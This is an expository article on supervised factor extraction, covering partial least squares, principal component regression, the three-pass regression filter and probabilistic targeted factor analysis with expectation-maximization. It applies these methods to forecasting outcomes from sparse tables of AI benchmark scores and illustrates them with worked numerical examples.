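# Supervised Factor Extraction and Probabilistic Partial Least Squares for Forecasting from AI Evaluation Scores

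## Predicting a few outcomes from many noisy indicators

Supervised factor extraction is a family of statistical methods for forecasting from many overlapping measurements. The methods compress the measurements into a few factors, unobserved variables that each move several measurements together, and use the outcome of interest to choose which factors to keep. The best-known method is partial least squares, which Herman Wold developed in the 1970s. *Probabilistic Targeted Factor Analysis* (Herculano and Montoya-Blandón, 2026) describes how it has since spread widely through economics and finance, where forecasters often have a hundred or more data series to choose from.

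AI evaluation produces similar tables, in which each row is one AI model and each column holds the models' scores on one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. People usually want to know something else, such as how often a model will fail in a year of real use or how much it would speed up a professional team in a controlled trial. These outcomes are expensive to measure or arrive late, so they are available for few models. Benchmark scores are fairly plentiful, but *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Its table of public scores covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with only 23.3% of the cells filled.

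Each benchmark score is an indicator, a measured variable used for prediction, and the outcome is the target. The indicators form a matrix X with n rows and p columns, and the targets form a matrix Y with the same rows and q columns, where q is small. Everything below needs only one target, y.

A few statistical terms recur. The variance of a variable is its average squared difference from its mean. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their differences from their means, so it is positive when they tend to be high together and zero when they have no linear relation. Standardizing a variable means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Every standardized variable has variance 1, and the covariance of two standardized variables is their correlation. R-squared is the share of the target's variance that a set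 of predictions accounts for. It is 0 when the predictions do no better than always guessing the mean and 1 when they are perfect. Out-of-sample error is the average squared prediction error on rows not used in fitting. This is the error that matters for forecasting, because a flexible enough method can fit its own rows perfectly and still be useless for predicting new ones.

### One coefficient per indicator

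Ordinary regression predicts y with a weighted sum b₁x₁ + … + b_p x_p and picks the p coefficients that minimize the squared errors on the n available rows. Each coefficient also soaks up a little of the noise in those rows. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the exact cost when the variables follow a normal distribution. Suppose the indicators in the regression carry all the signal there is, and let σ² be the variance of the part of the target that they cannot predict. Then for p up to n − 2 the expected out-of-sample error is

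σ² × (1 + p / (n − p − 1)).

With 84 rows the formula works out as follows.

| Indicators in the regression (p) | Expected out-of-sample error, in multiples of σ² |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.14 |
| 42 | 2.02 |
| 70 | 6.38 |
| 80 | 27.7 |
| 82 | 83 |
| 83 to 85 | infinite |

When p is close to n, the regression can just fit every target value in the fitted rows, including the noise, but only with extreme coefficients. When p exceeds n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly. Choosing the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients makes the error fall again as p grows, a pattern that Belkin and others named double descent, but the error does not fall far enough to help much here. For 133 uncorrelated indicators and 84 rows, the noise term is 2.75σ² by the same theorem, and the regression also loses 37% of the signal. Benchmark scores are strongly correlated, so these two figures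 are only a guide to the size of the problem.

The correlation is also the way out. If many indicators rise and fall together because a few factors move them all, then a forecaster needs the factors and can dispense with the individual columns. A factor model writes this down as

x = P f + noise,  y = Q f + noise,

where f holds the k factors. The entries of P and Q are loadings: a loading is the amount by which an indicator or a target changes when a factor rises by one unit. Given the factors, the regression has k coefficients to estimate in place of p. With two factors and 84 rows the multiplier in the formula above falls to 1.02.

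The factors are unobserved, so they have to be estimated. In *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, Stock and Watson (2002) proposed estimating them from the indicators alone and then regressing the target on the estimates, a method that became standard in macroeconomics. They proved that the resulting forecasts approach those made with the true factors as the numbers of rows and indicators both grow. The proof assumes that every factor accounts for a non-negligible part of the average variance of the indicators.

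### Principal components

The estimation step in that recipe is principal component analysis (PCA). It looks for the weighted sum of the indicators that varies most across the rows. Let S be the p × p covariance matrix of the indicators and a a list of p weights. The weighted sum Xa has variance aᵀSa. Larger weights would inflate this without limit, so PCA fixes their length at aᵀa = 1. Maximizing under that constraint, as Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show with a Lagrange multiplier λ, leads to

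S a = λ a.

A list of weights that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of S, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by aᵀ gives aᵀSa = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance of the weighted sum. The first principal component therefore uses the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second uses the one with the next largest and is uncorrelated with the first, and so on down to the p-th. For standardized indicators, the eigenvalues add up to p, so each component accounts for a share λ/p of the total variance. A common but subjective rule is to keep enough components to account for 70% of the total variance.

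It makes sense to look for high variance because, when indicators are added together, independent noise partly cancels while a shared factor accumulates. Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate principal component analysis with nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth of an early mammal. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance and is roughly the overall size of a tooth. The second accounts for only 16.7% and contrasts length with height and width, but it is the one that separates the teeth into what look like two kinds of animal.

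Principal component regression (PCR) keeps the first m components and regresses the target on them. Since the components are uncorrelated, their contributions to R-squared add up. For a standardized target, each component contributes its squared covariance with the target divided by its eigenvalue. A smaller m makes the estimate more stable but biases it, unless the target depends mostly on the components kept (Green and Romanov, 2024, *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression*).

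### Ten indicators and two factors

A small example shows what can go wrong. Ten standardized indicators depend on two uncorrelated factors, A and B, each with variance 1. Eight indicators load 0.8 on A and the other two load 0.8 on B. Each indicator also has its own independent noise with variance 0.36, so its total variance is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The target is 0.7 times B plus noise with variance 0.51, so its total variance is 0.49 + 0.51 = 1. Factor A is a nuisance factor, meaning that it affects many indicators but not the target. In an evaluation table, A might be a skill that eight benchmarks measure in slightly different ways, while the outcome depends on another skill that only two benchmarks measure.

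Two indicators of the same factor have correlation 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and two indicators of different factors have correlation 0. For a group of m indicators with mutual correlation r, the equally weighted sum, with its weight vector scaled to length 1, has variance 1 + (m − 1)r. This variance is 1 + 7 × 0.64 = 5.48 for the A group and 1 + 0.64 = 1.64 for the B group, and these are the two leading eigenvalues. The other eight eigenvalues are all 0.36 and reflect only noise. The ten eigenvalues sum to 10, the number of indicators.

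The first component is an average of the eight A indicators. Its covariance with the target is zero, so PCR with one component has an R-squared of 0. The second component is (x₉ + x₁₀)/√2. Each of its two indicators has covariance 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with the target, so the component has covariance 0.79 and contributes 0.79² / 1.64 = 0.38 to R-squared, which is the total for PCR with two components. Knowing B directly would give an R-squared of 0.49, and the difference comes from the noise in the two indicators.

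In this example, B is no noisier than A and its indicators have the same loadings, so it comes second only because fewer columns measure it. The choice of columns determines the order of the components, regardless of the target.

The choice of method matters a lot when there are few rows. The next table shows the results of applying the regression formula to 20 rows, assuming the means and component weights are known.

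| Predictors, with 20 rows | Expected out-of-sample error |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the mean) | 1.00 |
| First component | 1.06 |
| First two components | 0.69 |
| All ten indicators | 1.30 |

Regression on all ten indicators can use all the information in B, but it still does worse than guessing the mean. PCR with two components does well, while PCR with one does slightly worse than no model. The 0.69 is a little optimistic because in practice the component weights are also estimated. Green and Romanov give a limiting formula for the squared overlap between a true component and its sample counterpart, where 1 is a perfect match. For B, the formula gives about 0.84 here, but this is a rough guide because the formula assumes large matrices and we have only ten columns. When p is comparable to n and a factor is weaker than B, the overlap can fall to zero. In the extreme case, the top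 sample component explains none of the target even though the top true component explains all of it.

Keeping enough components to explain 70% of the variance does not reliably capture B. It does here, because the first component explains 54.8% and the first two explain 71.2%, so the rule keeps both. But with twenty indicators loading 0.9 on A and two loading 0.9 on B, the first component alone explains 74.5%, so the rule keeps only that component and misses B.

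Boivin and Ng (2003), in *Are More Data Always Better for Factor Analysis?*, ran a larger simulation of the same kind, with two factors, several groups of series and two equally predictable targets, one for each factor. When the data over-represented one factor, forecasts of the other factor's target from a single component were "disastrous". Keeping more components fixed most of the problem, but the target that depended on the less prominent factor always had the worse forecasts, because each extra estimated factor adds sampling noise. They found a similar pattern in 147 monthly US economic series. Factors from the 46 series on prices, money, interest rates and exchange rates forecast output and employment better than factors from all 147, apparently because the full set has so many series on real activity that they dominate its leading components.

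### Do small components matter in practice?

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether low-variance components matter in regression. Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey thought they were unlikely to, because nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) gives counterexamples. The most intuitive is predicting the height of the cloud base over an airport. The height depends on humidity, and hence on the difference between the surface temperature and the dewpoint (the temperature at which the air would be saturated). The two temperatures rise and fall together, so their sum accounts for most of the variance and their difference ends up in the last component. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973, that component had 0.4% of the variance and was easily the best predictor. In a chemical engineering example,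 a component with 0.06% of the variance belonged in the regression.

Four chosen examples cannot show how common the problem is. Jolliffe suspected it was rather common, but two older textbook examples did not show it. The theoretical argument is harder to dispute, because PCA computes its components from the indicators alone. *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression* (2009) cites David Cox's 1968 observation that there is no reason in principle why the leading components should contain the information about the target. Herculano and Montoya-Blandón think that in economics the quantity of interest is often not the main source of variation in the data.

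The output of PCA also does not show whether a dropped component matters for predicting the target. In the ten-indicator example, the eigenvalues would still be 5.48 and 1.64 if the target depended on A. In *A note on the variance in principal component regression*, van der Veen (2023) explains that eigenvalues cannot reveal the lack of fit caused by dropping an important component, and that PCR can then even have a higher variance than ordinary regression, which removes its main attraction. *When are novel methods for analyzing complex chemical mixtures in epidemiology beneficial?* (2025), a review, warns that PCR can miss a chemical exposure that has a small weight in the retained components but a large effect on health, and that the fitted model does not quantify this risk.

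One remedy, which Jolliffe notes was the original idea in PCR, is to treat components like any other predictors and keep those that correlate with the target, whatever their variance. This works in the example because the second component has a correlation of 0.62 with y. But it uses the target only after PCA has fixed the components. Giglio, Xiu and Zhang explain in *Prediction When Factors are Weak* that if a factor is weak enough, the components can be nearly unrelated to it. In that case, there may be no good component to select.

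In the raw data, the target has covariance 0 with each of the eight A indicators and 0.56 with each of the two B indicators. Partial least squares starts from these ten covariances, which PCA does not use.

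## How partial least squares builds a factor from the target

Partial least squares (PLS) turns those covariances into weights. An indicator that moves closely with the target gets a large weight, one that moves against it gets a negative weight, and one with zero covariance gets zero weight. The weighted sum of the indicators is the first component. PLS then forecasts the target by regressing it on one or more such components.

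### The steps for one target

The algorithm needs only covariances and regressions on a single variable. Groen and Kapetanios (2008) describe a simple version in *Revisiting Useful Approaches to Data-Rich Macroeconomic Forecasting*. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Standardize the indicators and subtract the mean from the target.
2. Compute the covariance of each indicator with the target. The list of covariances is s = Xᵀy / n. Divide it by its length to get the weights w.
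3. Form the component t = Xw.
4. Regress the target on t.
5. Regress each indicator on t and replace the indicator with its residual. This step is called deflation.
6. Go back to step 2 with the residuals, and stop after k components.

After deflation, what remains of each indicator is uncorrelated with t. Without this step, the second round would give the same weights as the first. Some versions also replace the target with its residual, but this doesn't change the weights, because the deflated indicators have the same covariance with the residual as with the target.

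Step 2 finds the weight vector of length 1 whose weighted sum has the greatest covariance with the target. The covariance of Xw with y is wᵀs, which, for a fixed length of w, is largest when w points in the same direction as s. Each later component maximizes the same covariance while staying uncorrelated with the components before it.

Standardizing the indicators matters more in PLS than in ordinary regression. Cook and Su point out in *Scaled Predictor Envelopes and Partial Least-Squares Regression* that PLS forecasts change when the units of the indicators change, which tends to limit the method to indicators in the same or similar units. If one benchmark score is a percentage and another is a fraction, then without standardization the first score's covariance with the target is 100 times larger than it would be as a fraction, so that score dominates the component.

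### One component in the ten-indicator example

With population covariances, meaning those that an unlimited number of rows would give, s is zero for the eight indicators of the nuisance factor A and the same positive number for the two indicators of B. The weights are therefore zero on A and 1/√2 on each B indicator, and the first component is

t = (x₉ + x₁₀) / √2.

This is the component that came second in PCA, so PLS reaches an R-squared of 0.38 with one component where PCR needed two.

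The second round of the algorithm shows that no weighted sum of the ten indicators can do better than 0.38. Deflation leaves the A indicators unchanged and replaces x₉ with (x₉ − x₁₀)/2 and x₁₀ with (x₁₀ − x₉)/2. B cancels out of both differences, so all ten covariances with the target are now zero and the algorithm cannot build a second component.

A real table gives only sample covariances. With 20 rows, each of the eight zero covariances would be off by about 0.22, so the component would include some of A.

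### Between principal components and least squares

The quantity that PLS maximizes splits into familiar parts:

cov(Xw, y)² = corr(Xw, y)² × var(Xw) × var(y).

The last term does not depend on the weights. PCA maximizes only the variance of the weighted sum, and least squares maximizes only the correlation. PLS compromises by maximizing the product of the two, so it does not always ignore irrelevant variance as neatly as in the example above.

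Suppose the target instead depends equally on both factors, as 0.5A + 0.5B plus noise with variance 0.5. Every indicator now has covariance 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with the target, so the first PLS component is the average of all ten. Eight of the ten measure A, so the average mostly reflects A, even though B has the same weight in the target.

| Predictors | Population R-squared |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.23 |
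| First PLS component | 0.34 |
| Two principal components, two PLS components, or all ten indicators | 0.43 |

More rows would not close the gap between 0.34 and 0.43, because one-component PLS and ordinary least squares estimate different population models here. Olive and Zhang (2025) show in *One component partial least squares, high dimensional regression, data splitting* that this is often the case.

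Unlike PCR and ridge regression, PLS can make some coefficients larger than their least squares values. Along each eigenvector of S, PCR multiplies the least squares coefficient by 1 if it keeps the component and by 0 if it drops it. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. One-component PLS multiplies it by λ/λ̄, where λ is the eigenvalue and λ̄ is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared length of s in each direction. It therefore inflates at least one coefficient unless all the eigenvalues with nonzero weight are equal. In the same example, λ̄ is 4.71, so PLS shrinks the B coefficient to 1.64/4.71 = 0.35 of its least squares value and inflates the A coefficient by a factor of 5.48/4.71 = 1.16.

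The multipliers also depend on the target, because s does. As *Kernel Partial Least Squares is Universally Consistent* (2009) notes, PLS fitted values are therefore not a linear function of the target values, which means much of the standard theory for ridge regression and PCR does not apply to PLS.

### How many components

The algebra becomes simpler without the deflation steps. Inge Helland proved in 1990 that the first k weight vectors span the same space as

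s, Ss, S²s, …, Sᵏ⁻¹s,

which mathematicians call a Krylov space. PLS with k components is least squares restricted to coefficient vectors in this space. Multiplying by S stretches each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the list produces new directions only as long as s contains eigenvectors with different eigenvalues. In the original example, s is itself an eigenvector and one component is enough. When the target depends on both A and B, s mixes two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 5.48 and 1.64, and PLS needs two components.

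If the table had five indicators of each factor, both eigenvalues would be 3.56, and one PLS component would be enough for any mixture of A and B, whereas PCR would generally still need two. Ahn and Bae (2022), in *Forecasting with Partial Least Squares*, prove a large-sample version of this, in which the best number of PLS components is the number of different variances among the factors that matter, after scaling the factors so that their loadings are comparable. That number can be much smaller than the number of factors. Singer, Krivobokova and colleagues (2015) cite earlier work that also found that PLS often needs far fewer components than PCR.

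Each unnecessary component also does more harm in PLS. Once earlier components have captured the real covariances with the target, the next set of weights reflects sampling error, specifically the errors that happen to fit the target in the available rows. In the extreme case that Ahn and Bae consider, where the indicators are pure noise, the first PLS component still has a positive R-squared in the fitted rows, even in very large samples, unless the rows far outnumber the indicators.

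For a large table of independent, standardized noise with as many indicators as rows, the known eigenvalue distribution of random matrices gives the following results for the size of the effect.

| PLS components | R-squared in the fitted rows | Out-of-sample error (always guessing the mean = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.88 |

A few principal components of the same noise would have an R-squared close to 0 in the fitted rows and an out-of-sample error close to 1, because PCA does not use the target to choose them. So a good fit in those rows is much weaker evidence that the model will predict new rows well with PLS than with PCR.

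In Ahn and Bae's simulations, which contain real factors, out-of-sample performance also often drops sharply beyond the theoretically best number of components, and it often peaks earlier. The first component provides most of the predictive power, even when theory calls for more components. Cross-validation, which chooses the number of components by leaving out some rows and predicting them, did not always find the best number, and using one component often gave better forecasts than using the number it chose.

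### Several targets

With q targets, the covariances form a p × q matrix, XᵀY, and there is more than one way to extend PLS. The classic algorithm is Wold's NIPALS, short for nonlinear iterative partial least squares. It looks for weights w on the indicators and c on the targets, both of length 1, that give Xw and Yc the greatest possible covariance. It starts with one target column as u and repeats four steps until the weights settle:

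- w = Xᵀu, rescaled to length 1
- t = Xw
- c = Yᵀt, rescaled to length 1
- u = Yc

It then deflates the indicators with t and starts again. With one target, c is always 1 and the loop reduces to the algorithm above.

The same first pair of weights comes from the singular value decomposition (SVD) of XᵀY. An SVD writes a matrix as a sum of terms d w cᵀ, where d is a positive number called a singular value and the weight vectors in different terms are at right angles. The pair with the largest d has the greatest covariance. PLS-SVD takes its further pairs from the same decomposition, without deflation (Etievant and Viallon, 2020, *On some limitations of probabilistic models for dimension-reduction*). PLS-SVD treats the indicators and targets symmetrically, whereas PLS regression builds components from the indicators to predict the targets.

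The two methods therefore differ from the second component onward. The components of PLS regression are uncorrelated, while those of PLS-SVD can be correlated, although their weight vectors are orthogonal. PLS-SVD also has at most q components, because XᵀY has only q columns. With a single target it has only one component, so its R-squared in the example with two relevant factors would stay at 0.34.

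A third version, SIMPLS, keeps the components uncorrelated without deflating the indicators. SIMPLS and NIPALS maximize the same covariance under different constraints, as Chun and Keleş (2010) explain in *Sparse partial least squares regression for simultaneous dimension reduction and variable selection*. The two methods give the same forecasts for one target but can give different forecasts for several.

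Combining several targets helps if their coefficients on the indicators are proportional, because each target then gives another noisy estimate of the same weights. If the targets depend on different factors, forcing them to share components can make the forecasts worse. Chun and Keleş also recommend rescaling the targets if their noise levels differ.

### The three-pass regression filter

Knowing the algorithm is not enough to tell when its forecasts are good. For economic data, the best-known answer comes from Kelly and Pruitt (2015), who built a slightly more general method from ordinary regressions in *The three-pass regression filter*. Their method uses a proxy, a variable that depends on the factors relevant to the target. The simplest proxy is the target itself.

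In the first pass, the forecaster regresses each indicator separately on the proxy across all rows. The slope measures how sensitive the indicator is to the proxy. In the second pass, the forecaster regresses each row's p indicator values on the p slopes from the first pass, and the slope of this regression estimates the factor in that row. In the third pass, the forecaster regresses the target (in economic forecasting, its value one period later) on the estimated factor. To get a second factor, the forecaster can use the errors of the first set of predictions as a second proxy and repeat all three passes with both proxies.

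In the ten-indicator example, the first pass gives slopes of 0 for the A indicators and 0.56 for the B indicators. If the second pass has no constant term, its slope in each row is (x₉ + x₁₀)/1.12. This is the PLS component in different units, so R-squared is again 0.38. Herculano and Montoya-Blandón note that PLS is the special case of the filter with standardized indicators, no constants in the first two passes, and proxies built from the target as above.

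If the second pass includes a constant, the regression measures each slope relative to the average slope of 0.112, so the A indicators get negative weights and R-squared falls to 0.21.

Kelly and Pruitt prove that the filter's forecasts approach the best possible forecast, the one that uses the true factors and coefficients, as the numbers of rows and indicators both grow. The forecaster has to specify only the number of relevant factors, however many nuisance factors there are. The proof needs several conditions:

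- Each factor must be strong, which means that it affects a non-negligible share of the indicators however many there are.
- The noise in different indicators can be only weakly correlated.
- The indicators can be related to the target only through the factors.
- The proxies must between them depend on all the relevant factors and on none of the nuisance factors.

These are close to the conditions under which PCR works. Groen and Kapetanios point out that PLS and PCR give the same forecasts in large samples if the factors are strong and the forecaster keeps enough components. In this setting, PLS can use fewer components than PCR because it can leave out nuisance factors.

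Groen and Kapetanios doubt the third condition. An indicator may contain useful information that no other indicator shares, in which case even knowing the factors perfectly is not enough. For example, a benchmark may test a specific skill that the outcome also requires. They conjecture that once PLS has extracted the true factors, further components can pick up some of this specific information, which PCR with the usual number of components would miss. This is a reason to use more components, although the evidence on overfitting favors using fewer.

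### More indicators than rows

Chun and Keleş reached a much less encouraging conclusion while working with gene expression data, which can have thousands of indicators (p) and only tens of rows (n). They proved that, under their assumptions, the PLS coefficients converge to the true ones if p/n goes to zero, but not if p grows in proportion to n. Compressing the indicators into a few components does not prevent this, because PLS still has to estimate p covariances to find the weights.

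The most important assumption is that the total signal in the indicators stays bounded as p grows. New columns are then mostly noise. Each noise column gets a small weight by chance, and with enough columns these weights add up.

The ten-indicator example can show how much harm this does. We add columns of pure noise and let the number of rows grow without limit, keeping the ratio of noise columns to rows fixed. One PLS component then gives these results.

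| Noise indicators per row | R-squared in the fitted rows | R-squared in new rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Unlimited data does not help, because the number of noise columns grows with the number of rows. To fix this, Chun and Keleş propose sparse PLS, which shrinks all the weights towards zero and removes those that are too small.

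If the extra columns instead all measure B as well as x₉ and x₁₀ do, their independent noise averages out and R-squared rises towards 0.49, the value for B itself. Cook and Forzani (2018), in *Big data and partial least-squares prediction*, show that in some settings of this kind the errors of one-component predictions shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the usual rate, whatever the relationship between n and p. Cook and Forzani (2019), in *Partial least squares prediction in high-dimensional regression*, cover more general cases. PLS does best in what they call abundant regressions, where many indicators carry information about the target, and tends to do badly in sparse ones, where few do. *On optimal linear prediction* (2024) goes further, citing their results as strong evidence that PLS should be the method of choice for abundant regressions.

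So the two sets of results are consistent. Kelly and Pruitt's results also fall in the abundant case, because they assume strong factors, and a strong relevant factor affects more indicators as the table grows. Groen and Kapetanios studied factors so weak that the indicators become almost uncorrelated. They found that one-component PLS can still reach the best possible fit if every indicator contributes a little to the target, but their proof requires p to be small compared with √n, which is about 9 for 84 rows.

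Nuisance factors still cause trouble when a regression is abundant. A huge version of the ten-indicator table, with 80% of the columns still measuring A and 20% measuring B, would give an abundant regression. The leakage of A into the first component would shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but it would start large because A has so many columns. With 84 rows, a typical sampling error would give A about 0.6 times as much weight as B in the component, and adding more columns in the same proportions would not reduce that ratio.

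Castelli, Gannaz and Marteau (2024), in *A non-asymptotic upper bound in prediction for the PLS estimator*, give a guarantee for a finite number of rows. It requires the signal in each of the Krylov directions to be large enough compared with the noise. For one component, the requirement is

sᵀSs ≥ C × (τ²/n) × λ₁ × (λ₁ + … + λ_p),

where τ² is the variance of the part of the target that the indicators cannot predict, λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of S, and C is a constant that depends on how certain the guarantee has to be. A nuisance factor with many indicators raises λ₁ and adds nothing to the left side, so it increases the number of rows needed. With their constant for 95% certainty, the ten-indicator example would need about 20,000 rows. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and PLS can work with far fewer, so the number is useless as a guide to sample size. Nor can a forecaster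 check the condition on real data, because it involves the true covariances with the target. Castelli and colleagues show that adding a ridge penalty to the regression on the Krylov directions removes the need for the condition, at the price of some extra bias.

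## The probabilistic model and how expectation-maximization fits it

A probability model can estimate how far off a forecast might be and handle missing scores, which the partial least squares steps above cannot do. It can do both because it describes how hidden factors and random noise could have generated the whole table. Probabilistic PLS (PPLS) is a family of such models. Herculano and Montoya-Blandón designed a version for forecasting called probabilistic targeted factor analysis (PTFA).

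For each row, PTFA assumes

x = P f + e,  y = Q f + u.

The k factors in f are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise e is isotropic, meaning that it has the same variance σx² in every indicator and is uncorrelated across indicators. The noise u is also isotropic, with variance σy² in every target. All the noise terms are normal and independent of each other and of the factors, so indicators and targets are related only through the factors. The model has no constants because it works with standardized columns.

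Stack P on top of Q to get a matrix L, and let Σ be the diagonal matrix of noise variances. The model then implies that the p + q variables in a row have the covariance matrix

C = L Lᵀ + Σ.

Fitting the model means choosing P, Q, σx² and σy² to make the observed table as probable as possible. Up to an additive constant, the log-likelihood is −(n/2) [log det C + tr(C⁻¹S_z)], where S_z is the sample covariance matrix of the indicators and targets together.

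The loadings that maximize the likelihood are not unique. Rotating the factors and the loadings to match leaves C unchanged, so two runs of the same software can return different loadings with the same likelihood. Forecasts do not change, since they depend only on PPᵀ and QPᵀ, but a forecaster should be careful about naming the factors.

Herculano and Montoya-Blandón treat normal, isotropic noise as a working assumption and argue that the estimates remain consistent without it if the factor structure is correct. They also rely on a large-sample result from Barigozzi and Luciani (2019), *Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Inference of Large Approximate Dynamic Factor Models*. In that setting, as the number of rows (n) and the number of indicators (p) both grow, the errors in the loadings shrink in proportion to 1/√n and the errors in the factors in proportion to 1/√p. More rows therefore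 improve the loadings, but estimating a row's factors accurately takes many indicators even when the loadings are known exactly.

### Estimating the factors in one row

Suppose for now that the loadings and noise variances are known. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of f given x and y is proportional to

exp{ −½ [ ‖x − Pf‖²/σx² + ‖y − Qf‖²/σy² + fᵀf ] }.

The first two terms penalize factor values that fit the row badly, and the last penalizes values far from zero. Expanding the squares gives a quadratic term fᵀ(I + PᵀP/σx² + QᵀQ/σy²)f and a linear term −2fᵀ(Pᵀx/σx² + Qᵀy/σy²). Completing the square shows that f has a normal distribution with covariance matrix and mean

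Ω = (I + PᵀP/σx² + QᵀQ/σy²)⁻¹,

m = Ω (Pᵀx/σx² + Qᵀy/σy²).

The estimate weights each variable in proportion to its loading divided by its noise variance. The identity matrix I comes from the assumption that factors have variance 1, and it shrinks the estimate towards zero when the row has little information. Ω does not depend on the values in the row, so with complete data every row has the same uncertainty.

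### One round of expectation-maximization

In practice neither the factors nor the parameters are known. If the factors were known, ordinary regressions would give the loadings, and if the loadings were known, the formulas above would give the factors. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between estimating the factors and estimating the loadings, using the current estimate of one to update the other.

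The E-step computes Ω from the current parameters and applies the formula for m to every row. In matrix form,

M = (XP/σx² + YQ/σy²) Ω,

where M has one row of factor estimates for each row of the table. The algorithm also needs the expected value of FᵀF, where F holds the true factors:

V = nΩ + MᵀM.

The M-step then updates the parameters, in this order:

- P = XᵀM V⁻¹
- Q = YᵀM V⁻¹
- σx² = [‖X‖² − tr(PᵀP V)] / (np)
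- σy² = [‖Y‖² − tr(QᵀQ V)] / (nq)

Here ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X. The loading updates are regressions of the columns on the estimated factors, but with V in place of the usual MᵀM. The extra nΩ is needed because M contains estimates, which vary less than the factors themselves.

An EM iteration never lowers the likelihood, but EM can stop at a local maximum, and the starting values matter. If all loadings start at zero, M is zero and the loadings stay at zero. Two factors that start with identical loadings also stay identical.

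A small example of the arithmetic uses only the target and the two B indicators from the ten-indicator example, x₉ and x₁₀. The true loadings are 0.8 for each indicator and 0.7 for the target, and the true noise variances are σx² = 0.36 for each indicator and σy² = 0.51 for the target. EM uses only the covariances of the data, which for unlimited rows are 0.64 between the two indicators and 0.56 between each indicator and the target. In this example, EM starts with one factor and with all three loadings and both noise variances set to 0.5.

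The E-step gives Ω = 1 / (1 + 0.5/0.5 + 0.25/0.5) = 0.4 and m = 0.4 (x₉ + x₁₀ + y). A row with both scores equal to 1 and an outcome of 2 therefore gets a factor estimate of 1.6.

For the M-step, the average of m² over the rows is 0.16 × 6.52 = 1.043, so V/n = 0.4 + 1.043 = 1.443. The average product of m with either indicator is 0.4 × (1 + 0.64 + 0.56) = 0.88, and with the target it is 0.4 × (0.56 + 0.56 + 1) = 0.848. The updates are:

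- loading of each indicator: 0.88 / 1.443 = 0.610
- loading of the target: 0.848 / 1.443 = 0.588
- σx² = 1 − 0.88² / 1.443 = 0.463
- σy² = 1 − 0.848² / 1.443 = 0.502

Repeating the two steps moves the parameters towards the true values.

| Iteration | Indicator loadings | Target loading | σx² | σy² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.588 | 0.463 | 0.502 |
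| 2 | 0.672 | 0.631 | 0.426 | 0.493 |
| 5 | 0.756 | 0.679 | 0.378 | 0.498 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.360 | 0.510 |

### Fitted values are not forecasts

The factor estimate m contains y. That is fine during fitting, when the outcomes are known, but a forecaster with a new row has only x. The right formulas for the new row leave out the target:

Ωₓ = (I + PᵀP/σx²)⁻¹,  mₓ = Ωₓ Pᵀx/σx².

Since y = Qf + u, and f given x has mean mₓ and covariance Ωₓ, the forecast has

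mean Q mₓ and covariance Q Ωₓ Qᵀ + σy² I.

The mean also equals QPᵀ(PPᵀ + σx²I)⁻¹x, so it is a weighted sum of the indicators like any other linear forecast.

With the true parameters of the small case, Ωₓ is 0.220 and the forecast is 0.341 (x₉ + x₁₀). The forecast error has variance 0.49 × 0.220 + 0.51 = 0.618, which corresponds to the R-squared of 0.38 that PLS reached. The 95% interval is the forecast ± 1.54 (1.96 × √0.618), compared with ± 1.96 with no data on the row.

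The factor estimate used in fitting is 0.403 (x₉ + x₁₀) + 0.249y. Multiplying it by the target loading gives a fitted value that includes a multiple of the outcome itself. For a row with scores of 1 and 1 and an outcome of 2, the forecast is 0.68 and the fitted value is 0.91. Over all rows, the fitted values have an R-squared of 0.58. Even a forecaster who knew factor B exactly could reach only 0.49, so the 0.58 does not measure forecasting accuracy. It is too high because the factor estimate uses the outcome, not because of overfitting in the usual sense, since the parameters here are exactly right.

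The software's PyPI page, *Probabilistic Targeted Factor Analysis (PTFA)*, lists `fitted()` for the rows used in fitting and `predict(X)` for new rows. Only `predict(X)` is suitable for measuring out-of-sample error.

The interval above accounts for uncertainty in the new row's factors, through QΩₓQᵀ, and for the target's own noise, through σy². It treats P, Q, the noise variances, the number of factors, and the means and standard deviations used for standardizing as if they were known exactly. PTFA has no simple formula for how much uncertainty in the estimated parameters adds to forecast error, but ordinary regression shows how large the effect can be. With 20 rows, uncertain regression coefficients raise the out-of-sample error variance by 6% with one predictor and by 111% with ten. With ten predictors, a nominal 95% interval that ignored this increase would contain the outcome only about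 82% of the time.

### Models with two sets of factors

PTFA has one set of factors for both blocks of variables. el Bouhaddani, Uh and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic partial least squares model*, use two linked sets, writing (with some letters changed here)

x = W t + e,  y = C g + u,  g = B t + h.

The indicators depend on the factors t, and the targets depend on the factors g. B is a diagonal matrix, so each target factor is a multiple of exactly one indicator factor plus noise h with variance σh². The columns of W are orthonormal, and so are the columns of C.

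These constraints remove the rotation problem. The factors in t must be uncorrelated, the entries of B must be positive, and the product of a factor's variance and its entry in B must be different for every factor. El Bouhaddani and colleagues prove that only the signs of the loadings then remain arbitrary. They wanted researchers to be able to compare loadings across studies, which would make little sense if each fit could be rotated differently.

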